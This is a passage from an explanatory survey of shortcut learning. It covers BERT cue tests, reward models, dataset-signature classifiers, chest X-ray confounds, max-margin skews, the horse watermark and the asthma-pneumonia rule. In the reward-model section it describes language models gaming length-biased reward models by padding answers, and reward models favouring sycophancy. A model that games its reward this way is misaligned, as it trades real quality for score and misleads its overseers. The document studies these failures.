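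Eisenstein has the stronger argument about detection. Counting words can produce a useful list of possible shortcuts, but in a large dataset the list would include most common words. For example, in Ravuru and Srivastava's study of film reviews, words such as "superb" and "stupid" were strongly linked to favourable and unfavourable reviews and passed all the statistical checks. But when they reworded reviews to remove these words while preserving the opinion, BERT's predictions hardly changed, and the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could examine. BERT was responding to the opinion, or at least to enough different signs of it that it didn't depend on any one list of words.

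### Reward models and automated judges

Developers often train large language models to produce answers that people prefer, using a *reward model* as a stand-in for those people, and the reward model can learn shortcuts of its own. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person chose one over the other. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) matches how likely people are to prefer the first answer to the second. If people mostly chose the longer answer, scoring longer answers higher improves the match, whatever their reasons were. A language model trained against that score can then earn reward by padding its answers, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

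Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat this as shortcut learning. They trained a standard reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model. Its scores correlated strongly with answer length, and less strongly with tone and *sycophancy* (agreeing with and flattering the user). Their alternative, PRISM, penalises the reward model during training when its scores follow such attributes. This reduced the correlations almost to zero, and PRISM had the highest average score, 71.0%, of the models they compared on the RM-Bench benchmark.

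However, these are correlations, with the same weakness as a count of telltale words. A thorough answer is often longer than a careless one, so a perfect reward model might well give higher scores to longer answers, and driving the correlation to zero could make the scores worse. The attributes that PRISM measures even include helpfulness, which people want. Removing the correlation with three known shortcuts evidently did not make PRISM a good judge of quality. On the hardest third of RM-Bench, it chose the better answer only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while another model in the comparison reached 53.0%.

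Ravuru and Srivastava looked for similar cues in RewardBench2, another collection used to evaluate reward models. In its safety questions, an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted which answer counted as better. In another part, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length and formatting. They did not test a reward model on these cues, so they identified only shortcuts that a model could take. Some of the patterns may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

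Researchers have also used partial-input tests in evaluations of *AI agents*, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Some benchmarks ask a judge, usually a language model, to find the step at which a failed attempt went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares such judges with rules that use only a step's position. On one benchmark, rerunning the attempts could verify a decisive mistake in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the "correct" step was set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chose the last step was almost always right. On the failures with a verified mistake, the best positional rule performed close to chance.

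The fault in that benchmark lies in its labels, and a judge could score well on it with or without understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two cases by moving one cue within the record of an attempt while leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer moves with the cue, the judge was following it. The method also measures accuracy after the edit, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it to its new position.

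### Images and the newest models

Models that combine text with images also have a partial-input problem. Feng and colleagues noted in 2019 that a model could answer many questions in a popular visual question-answering benchmark without the picture, and that researchers had found the same fault in tests of visual dialogue and navigation. Scores without the image are harder to interpret for a large language model, which may answer correctly because the wording gives the answer away, because it has learned that bananas are usually yellow, or because its training data included the question and answer. All three make the benchmark a poor test of vision, but only the first is an artifact of how people wrote the questions. A developer can test whether a model uses the image it is given by replacing that image with an unrelated one, as Elazar and colleagues did for two image-and-text models.

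There is much less evidence about the old text cues for the largest models than for BERT. Elazar and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large language model that can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. As they gave it more examples, its accuracy rose but it became less sensitive to the part of the input they replaced, which a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed. UNMASK was published in 2026 but tested BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier work had established which cues they use and the method could be checked against it.

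Running old challenge sets on a current model would not settle whether it relies on shortcuts. HANS has been public since 2019, and a model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on its sentences or templates. A high score could then reflect the same narrow learning that McCoy and colleagues saw when they added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data. A convincing test would need new sentences, preferably each paired with an edited version that changes the right answer but keeps the suspected cue.

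## Training classifiers to name the dataset an image came from

Researchers can also look for unintended cues by comparing whole datasets. They label pictures from several datasets only with the name of the dataset each came from, train a classifier to predict that name, and test it on new pictures from the same datasets. If the datasets were all random samples of the same population of images, the classifier would score no better than chance. A score well above chance means that the pictures have *dataset signatures*, which are properties that reveal which dataset a picture came from. The score doesn't identify those properties, and researchers disagree about what they are.

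### Twelve datasets in 2011

Torralba and Efros introduced the experiment as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training pictures from each of twelve object-recognition datasets and trained a simple classifier on standard summaries of each picture, such as a tiny thumbnail. The best version named the right dataset for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

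Much of this was predictable, because some datasets showed city streets and others showed single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from images in five datasets. The classifier still named the correct dataset for 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

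They also measured how well a program trained on one dataset worked on others. In finding pictures that contained a car, programs had an average precision of 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the five others. These averages are a fair comparison because each of the six datasets counts equally in both. Results for a single program can mislead, because some datasets are easier than others. The program trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. A program trained to find people in ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet.

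### Three collections from the web

Developers later built much larger and more varied collections for training general-purpose models. Liu and He tested whether these still had signatures in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). They used YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). A network trained on a million pictures from each correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance. They then added three more large datasets and tried all 20 ways of choosing three from the six. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 combinations and above 80% for 16 of them.

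People find this much harder than neural networks do. Liu and He asked 20 machine-learning researchers to classify 100 pictures each, and let them browse the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked. The researchers averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. A network with 7,000 parameters, tiny by modern standards, scored 72.4%.

To check whether the networks were memorizing, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake datasets, which could not have different signatures. A network could memorize which fake dataset each training picture belonged to if there weren't too many pictures, but it scored only about 33% on new ones. With 100,000 pictures per set, training failed altogether. With the real datasets, more training pictures improved accuracy on new pictures, in one comparison from 43.2% with 10,000 per dataset to 76.8% with a million.

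Liu and He concluded that the networks had learned patterns that generalize. The control supports this, but a pattern can generalize without relating to what a picture shows. For example, the collections might have used different settings for JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks in images. Liu and He therefore altered all the pictures in ways that should hide such marks and trained new networks on them. Accuracy was 80.2% after strong colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise, 78.1% with heavy blurring, and 68.4% when they reduced the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels. They took this as evidence that the networks used more than low-level marks.

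To test whether the learned features were useful for recognising objects, the researchers kept a dataset-naming network fixed and trained only a new final layer to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. It scored 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights. Networks trained by two standard methods that use no labels scored 68.0% and 76.7%. This suggests that the dataset-naming network had learned something about the content of pictures, but not much.

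A classifier can distinguish a dataset even from a deliberate copy of it. ImageNetV2 was an attempt to follow the procedure behind ImageNet's validation set exactly, and the pictures in the two sets look very much alike. A classifier trained on only 8,000 pictures from each could still tell them apart 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What differs between the collections

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to find out what the networks were using to tell the datasets apart. They converted the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep only some of the information, and trained a new classifier on each form.

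| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of what kind of thing each pixel shows | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Sentence describing the picture | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Original pixels in random order | 52.2% |
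| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |

These scores overlap, so they can't be added up to show how much each kind of information contributes. Average colour helps mainly because YFCC's pictures are darker than the others. The descriptions, which another AI model wrote, reveal differences in subject. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, which is what Flickr users tend to upload. DataComp has many products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these differences arose partly because DataComp's makers selected pictures that resembled ImageNet's, which usually show a single object.

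They also tried to remove low-level marks by passing each picture through a network that compresses and then rebuilds it. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 77.4%, so they inferred that such marks probably matter less than content.

### The dispute over resolution

Neither team had ruled out the original size of the pictures as a cue. Liu and He gave the network only crops of 224 by 224 pixels so that it could not use size directly, but resizing leaves traces. A picture enlarged from 100 pixels across looks softer than one reduced from 640, and blurring or rebuilding both may not remove the difference.

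In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that these traces account for most of the accuracy. The three collections had quite different distributions of image size. DataComp's images were the most common at about 100 pixels across, and CC's were the most common at about 640. The three kinds of network they trained to name the datasets scored between 84% and 87%.

One test used computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 measuring 640 by 640 to CC. The networks had clearly learned to use traces of size. But they had to choose one of three answers for images unlike any in their training data, so the result doesn't measure how much they rely on size when a picture also shows a sofa or a beach.

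In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224, to make the traces more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%, which is still twice what guessing would achieve, and some of the fall may be due to lost detail. They also trained networks on only the detail that resizing removes, by shrinking each picture, enlarging it again and subtracting one version from the other. These networks scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than those trained on whole pictures. This is strong evidence that resizing leaves enough information to name the dataset, although the detail also includes the edges of objects.

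A proposed alternative measures differences in content without training on dataset names. The method describes each picture with DINOv2, a network trained to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. A standard algorithm sorts the pictures into three groups by similarity, without using their sources. The method then matches the groups to the datasets in whatever way gives the best score, which was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% by chance. The same method scored 81.80% at recovering the ten classes of CIFAR10, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

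The method also seems insensitive to resolution. When Saleknia and Sabokrou mixed DataComp pictures with copies that an AI program had enlarged, it separated them no better than chance (50.01%). A classifier trained on the same DINOv2 outputs told them apart with 76.61% accuracy. The two researchers conclude that ordinary dataset classification greatly overstates differences in content.

However, datasets with clearly different content can still get a low grouping score. Suppose two collections each contain 500 photos of animals and 500 of vehicles, all taken indoors in one collection and outdoors in the other. If the algorithm puts the animals in one group and the vehicles in the other, it will score 50%, even though anyone could name the source of every picture. More groups might reveal the difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten, and the match to the datasets stayed weak, with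 no steady improvement as they added groups. But ten is few for collections that cover most of what people photograph.

The written descriptions are better evidence about content, because a sentence such as "a dog is standing in a stream" contains no traces of resizing. Zeng and colleagues' classifier named the source from one sentence 63.8% of the time. The descriptions could still have reflected image size a little, for instance if the AI model described small pictures more vaguely, but that is unlikely to explain a score almost twice the chance rate. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found that the pictures their method grouped correctly had much the same themes that Zeng and colleagues described.

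The collections therefore differ in content by more than the grouping score suggests. But Liu and He's 84.7% accuracy doesn't measure that difference, and their experiments with damaged pictures did not rule out low-level marks, because one such mark, resolution, could survive the damage. Nobody has yet established how much of the accuracy on ordinary pictures comes from content and how much from low-level marks.

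### Naming the source of a text

Classifiers can also identify the source of text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance.

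They then altered the answers and trained the classifier again. It scored 88.9% with the words in random order, which means that much of the signature is in the choice of words. For example, GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". With every word replaced by a placeholder and only the formatting left, the classifier scored 73.1%. It scored 91.8% after another model translated the answers into Chinese, and 58.1% after a model summarised them. The signature therefore includes the content of the answers as well as their wording and formatting.

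Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied the text used to train language models. The datasets C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered them in similar ways. A classifier still identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it scored 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

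Some of these signatures come from how the data was processed, as with resolution in images. The program used to extract web page text for another dataset, DCLM-Baseline, often puts blank lines between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier using only word counts reached 63.5%.

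Language models also reproduce identifiable features of their training text. Mansour and Heckel took three language models, each trained on a different collection, and had them write passages freely. A classifier trained only on the original collections matched 89.15% of the passages to the right collection, almost the same as its 89.76% on the original text. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained two copies of one model, each on answers from a different model. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

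Two collections can differ even when a classifier scores low at telling them apart. Mansour and Heckel point out that two datasets may draw on the same sources in different proportions. If one is 60% news and 40% recipes, and the other is the reverse, a classifier that can only distinguish news from recipes will score at most 60%.

### From signature to shortcut opportunity

A signature is harmless if it is uncorrelated with the labels a model is learning to predict. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A with 1,000 from hospital B, and half of the 2,000 patients have pneumonia. The scans look different enough that a network can always tell which hospital each one came from. The table gives the accuracy of the rule "answer pneumonia if the scan is from hospital A".

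| Pneumonia cases at A | Pneumonia cases at B | Accuracy of naming the hospital | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 700 | 300 | 100% | 70% |
| 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

The signature is equally strong in every row, but it is a shortcut opportunity only when the hospitals have different rates of pneumonia. A model that learned this rule from the data in the last row would score 90% on an i.i.d. test, but 10% if the rates at the two hospitals were later reversed.

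An imperfect signature can still be useful. Let *s* be the share of scans whose hospital the network can identify, and *q* the share of patients whose diagnosis matches the rule. If the network's mistakes about the hospital are unrelated to the diagnosis, the rule's accuracy is *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*), which equals ½ + 2(*s* − ½)(*q* − ½). With *s* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.9, the accuracy is 74%. If either is ½, the accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

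A developer could therefore try to remove either the signature or its correlation with the label. Removing the signature is difficult, because classifiers could still name datasets after researchers had blurred the pictures, reworded the text or stripped out the formatting. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare it to Whac-a-Mole, because the network can find another cue when one is suppressed. It is often easier to equalise the rates of disease, as Zech and colleagues did in their experiment with two hospitals. But the developer has to do this for every label, because the 2,000 scans might have equal rates of pneumonia at both hospitals and very different rates of collapsed lung.

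Real pooled datasets can resemble the last row of the table. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes a research dataset that took most of its pneumonia cases from one public collection and most of its healthy cases from another. Its makers converted all the images to JPEG so that the file format would not be another cue. The collections may also differ in their patients' ages. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most patients in the PadChest collection are over 65, while most in two other large collections are between 40 and 65.

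Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, applied the naming test to four public chest X-ray collections, partly to learn whether medical models take shortcuts. Naming accuracy alone can't show whether they do, since it is 100% in every row of the table. We also need to know how often each disease occurs in each collection, and whether a model trained to diagnose the disease uses the collection's signature.

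In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that signatures can affect what a model predicts. They examined 47 networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. A simple classifier could often identify from those numbers alone how a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, even when a person could hardly see the difference. The researchers then classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures, and varied which training pictures had been processed in the same way as the test picture. Accuracy could rise when training pictures of the correct class matched the test picture's processing, and fall when those of other classes did.

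## Why simple and interpretable models take shortcuts too

Most of the models discussed so far have been neural networks, but much simpler models take shortcuts too. Even a classifier that only multiplies two numbers by fixed weights and adds the results can take one, and we can work out by hand how much the shortcut helps in training and hurts when conditions change.

### A shortcut with two features

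Suppose a label is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a classifier has to predict it from two features. The core feature, *x*₁, equals the label plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The shortcut feature, *x*₂, equals the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25, so it predicts the label more accurately.

The classifier that makes the fewest errors picks whichever label makes the two measurements more likely. If a feature has noise variance *v*, a value of *x* is e^(2*x*/*v*) times as likely when the label is +1 as when it is −1. This ratio is e^(2*x*₁) for the core feature and e^(8*x*₂) for the shortcut feature. Because the noise is independent, the ratios multiply and the exponents add. The best classifier therefore outputs +1 when 2*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ is positive, or equivalently, when *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is positive. If *x*₁ is 0.5 and *x*₂ is −0.3, the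 second sum is −0.7 and the output is −1, even though the core feature alone would give +1.

When the label is +1, the sum *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ averages 1 + 4 = 5. Its variance is 1 + 4² × 0.25 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The classifier is wrong only when the sum is below zero, which is 5/2.24 = 2.24 standard deviations below its average. That happens 1.3% of the time, and the error rate is the same for −1 by symmetry, so the accuracy is 98.7%. A classifier that used only the core feature would be wrong whenever the noise fell more than one standard deviation below average, so its accuracy would be 84.1%.

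Suppose the shortcut feature changes after training but the weights stay the same. If the feature no longer depends on the label, it averages 0, and the sum averages 1 when the label is +1. If its link with the label reverses, the feature averages −1 for that label, and the sum averages 1 − 4 = −3. The sum's standard deviation stays 2.24 in both cases.

| Shortcut feature | Average sum when the label is +1 | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with the core feature alone |
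|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| Uninformative | 1 | 67% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | −3 | 9% | 84.1% |

Nothing went wrong in training. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that produces one weight per feature, would settle near the weights 2 and 8 on this data, and more data would bring it closer to them. Anyone could read those weights, but they couldn't tell from them which feature was the intended one. On an i.i.d. test, this classifier would score nearly 15 points higher than one that ignored the shortcut feature. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on how likely the shortcut feature is to change.

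Each weight is proportional to one divided by the feature's noise variance, so even a poor cue, with a noise variance of 100, would get a small but nonzero weight. The best classifier would ignore the shortcut feature only if it carried no extra information, for instance because the core feature had no noise.

### When the core feature is enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why trained classifiers use spurious features even when the core features predict the label perfectly. They studied deliberately easy tasks. The spurious feature was a separate input that took only two values in training and was unrelated to the core features among examples with the same label. In one task, a linear classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added background value. The stronger the link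 between background and class in training, the less accurate the classifier was when they reversed that link in the test.

Correlation alone does not explain why a simple model takes a shortcut. Suppose every camel has a hump score of +1 and every cow −1, and the background is +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The four combinations of animal and background form the corners of a square. A *max-margin* classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so it separates the two animals by hump score and ignores the background. This holds even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because the boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are at each corner.

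Real animals vary, however, and a large group usually includes harder cases than a small one. Suppose the least obvious camel on sand has a hump score of only 0.2, while the least obvious of the few camels on grass scores 1, and the cows mirror the camels. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Using the hump score alone takes a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the square of that is 25. Weights of 5/3 for the hump and 2/3 for the background also work:

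- The hardest camel on sand scores 5/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 = 1.
- The hardest camel on grass scores 5/3 × 1 − 2/3 = 1.

The sum of squares is now only 3.2, so the classifier uses the background. It will mistake a new camel with a hump score of 0.3 for a cow if the camel is on grass, though the hump score alone was enough to classify every animal correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by their core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples. For a spurious feature that is ±1, they prove that its weight lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. In the camel example, *r* is 1/5, so the limits are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. As exceptions become rarer, *r* approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. With a weight of 1, reversing the background changes a score by 2,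 enough to put an example that scored 1 on the wrong side. The argument resembles Sagawa and colleagues' explanation of why large models memorize exceptions, but it works without a noisy core feature. It requires *r* to be small when exceptions are rare. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in two image collections that larger samples needed larger weights, and suspect the reason is that larger samples contain more hard examples.

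A second problem, a *statistical skew*, arises because training stops after a limited time. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, starts with weights near zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces error fastest. In the four-cornered example, suppose 95% of animals are on their usual background. At first, each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label, which is 1 for the hump and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background. If an example with score *s* for the correct label adds e^(−*s*) to the error, the background weight then approaches ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5, and stays there. The hump weight keeps growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time. The background's relative influence therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand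 steps to a million.

This classifier would still get every animal right with the backgrounds reversed, because the hump weight is always larger. It would fail if the backgrounds also became much more vivid than in training. To test the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each picture, one with an added mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed. They duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no new kinds of example, so they cannot create a geometric skew. But the networks trained on the duplicated pictures were more vulnerable to changes in the mark than those trained on equal numbers of each kind.

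Duplicating the exceptions, or giving them more weight, removes a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because the geometric skew depends on how many different examples each group contains. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that large networks still did badly on exceptions when the groups had equal weight, but did much better when the groups were equal in size.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks if neither skew is present. They conclude that "there is no one unique mechanism" even in the simplest tasks, and they expect many more mechanisms in deep networks and harder tasks. This gives less reason to expect a single remedy.

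### The horse classifier

The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag used a linear support vector machine, not a deep network. It first described small patches of each picture by how they differed from a set of typical patches, then combined the descriptions into a long list of numbers called a *Fisher vector*. The support vector machine, a max-margin classifier that tolerates some errors, made the final decision from this vector. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined the classifier in *Analyzing Classifiers*, several years before the work that popularised the name "Clever Hans" for such models.

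The classifier's shortcut for horses was not apparent from its test scores. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5% for horses, close to a deep network's 81.6%, although it was well behind across all 20 classes (60.0% to 72.1%). It also did fairly well on boats (70.9% to 77.2%), but it relied mainly on water at the bottom of the picture and classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. For sheep, it relied on the texture of the wool and scored 49.6%, far below the network's 74.0%.

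Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's heatmaps and found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Only about a fifth of horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier could not have reached its score with the tag alone.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network ignored the tag. The Fisher vector method computed separate descriptions for eight areas, including each quarter of the picture, so a tag that was always in the same corner had its own set of weights. The network had also learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, before it was trained on these pictures. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the models' design from that of their training data.

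Depth alone did not prevent the shortcut. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to treat these horse pictures as anomalies among ImageNet pictures, and the network learned to use the watermark. It also gave high anomaly scores to bars, grids and fences.

The Fisher vector classifier was not interpretable, even though its final step was linear, because its weights applied to thousands of abstract numbers. Bach and colleagues needed heatmaps to discover which parts of a picture had influenced the answer. To learn what people can do when they can read a rule directly, we need a model with meaningful inputs.

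### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a program that learned if-then rules from the hospital records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. One rule predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level.

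*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned a rule from the project's data that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), doctors told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing problems and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

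The rule would pass an i.i.d. test, and probably also a test at any hospital that treated people with asthma the same way. It would become dangerous once doctors used it to decide whom to send home, because patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive. The researchers wanted to know a patient's risk before treatment, but the labels recorded who had survived after treatment. An insurer estimating deaths under current care could use the rule unchanged.

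Other models learned the same pattern as the rule learner. Logistic regression gave asthma a negative weight, meaning lower risk. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' *generalized additive model*, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, also linked asthma to lower risk. Its AUC on the 4,352 test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. These models differ greatly in form but had similar scores. Cooper et al. (1997) had compared eight kinds of model on these patients, from if-then rules to a small neural network, and found few statistically significant differences in error.

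The neural network was the most accurate model in the original project, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, in which case the network might have recommended sending them home.

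### What people could see and what they had to know

Because the models were interpretable, the researchers saw the asthma rule before any patient was at risk and could correct it without retraining. In logistic regression, they could change the weight on asthma to zero or a positive number. In the additive model, a doctor can redraw the curve for a single feature without changing the rest of the model.

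Making the correction required knowing that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more intensive care, but call for further investigation before anyone edits the model. The 1990s team had missed both patterns because the rule learner had not produced rules about them. Later accounts list more conditions that the model links with lower risk, including heart disease and, in Caruana's 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, an obstructed airway.

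A suspicious pattern can also look sensible. The additive model predicted lower risk for patients without a recorded blood urea level, presumably because doctors seldom order that test for people who look healthy. Like the asthma rule, this pattern depends on what doctors did, but it is easier to overlook because it matches what a reader would expect. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led to the discovery that the data had no values between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which made the curve flat there. Someone had apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

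Reading a rule also does not establish why it holds. The explanation that asthma patients survived because of better care is plausible, but it came from the doctors' judgement, not an experiment. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia* describes a later study of 4,079 patients over 12 years, 139 of whom had asthma. Those with asthma were on average nine years younger than the others and had less severe pneumonia on arrival. Differences like these could explain part of the pattern in the older data, although the Pittsburgh models' inputs included each patient's age and many signs of severity. In the later study, people with asthma died at about the same rate as other patients, whereas in the older data they died less often.

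The data also could not supply a correct weight for asthma. Ambrosino and colleagues had acknowledged that their records covered only people in hospital, so using any model trained on them meant assuming that patients who did well there would do no worse at home. This warning applied to every rule the program might learn, and they could give it without examining any. They planned to check the assumption on data from patients treated in hospital and patients treated at home.

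### Why the pattern recurs

These models have little in common internally, but they were all fitted to labelled examples, so any cue that predicted the label could lower their training error, and using it would raise their scores on an i.i.d. test. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to train and copies the labels of the most similar stored examples, can rely on tempo to classify dance music.

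The four factors that Geirhos and colleagues name decide which cue a model relies on:

- Architecture affects which cues a model can easily represent. Separate weights for each corner made the copyright tag easy to use. In the star-and-moon example, a fully connected network learned to rely on location, which a convolutional design would have prevented.
- Training data includes anything the model learned earlier, such as what zebras and horses look like.
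- The usual *loss*, or measure of error, for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A modified loss can make it use more of the available information.
- The *optimizer*, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the time it runs affect how much early reliance on a cue remains. Large learning rates, meaning large changes to the weights at each step, favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small ones make complex patterns and memorization easier.

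Even simple models, in which ease can be measured, do not always learn the easiest solution. In the two-feature example, the best classifier uses both the cleaner feature and the other one, in proportion to the information they carry. The horse classifier also combined several strategies, none of which was enough for every picture. Geirhos and colleagues' summary, that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem", is therefore too strong.

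"Easiest" can also mean different things. If the easiest solution is the one with the smallest weights, a max-margin classifier learns it by definition, and in the camel example we could calculate beforehand that it would use the background. But in the four-cornered example, the solution with the smallest weights ignores the background, while a model trained by gradient descent for any realistic time still uses it. If the easiest solution is instead whatever training reaches first, the claim fits that result but is circular.

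One way to test Geirhos and colleagues' claim is to train a network on each cue separately and measure how quickly its errors fall. If the claim is right, a new network trained on data containing both cues should rely more on the cue the first network learned faster. Otherwise, the claim is wrong for that network, at least when ease is measured by learning speed.

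## Shortcuts in learning without labels

Labelling a million photographs by hand is expensive, so developers often train networks on labels that a program can make from the pictures themselves. This is *self-supervised learning*. For example, a program can rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a network to predict the angle. The developer wants the network's *representation* rather than the angles. The representation is the list of numbers the network computes for each picture before its output, and it is useful because a network that can detect which way up dogs and houses go should have learned something about them. She can then train a small classifier on those numbers for a *downstream task*, one she cares about, with far fewer labels.

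Naming the angle is a *pretext task*. Such tasks invite shortcuts because they matter only for what a network has to learn to solve them. A network can also name the angle from the lettering in a watermark. It would score well on new pictures, but its representation might describe lettering instead of dogs. In the cow and camel example, a good i.i.d. score at least showed that the model could sort photographs like the developer's own. A good score on a pretext task isn't useful by itself, so researchers judge these networks by their downstream accuracy.

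### Puzzles made from photographs

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut two square patches from a photograph, the second from one of the eight positions around the first. The network had to predict that position, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Someone who recognises a cat's eye and a cat's ear knows which goes above the other, so the task seemed to require knowledge of objects. The researchers expected the network to use lines and textures that continued from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to seven pixels.

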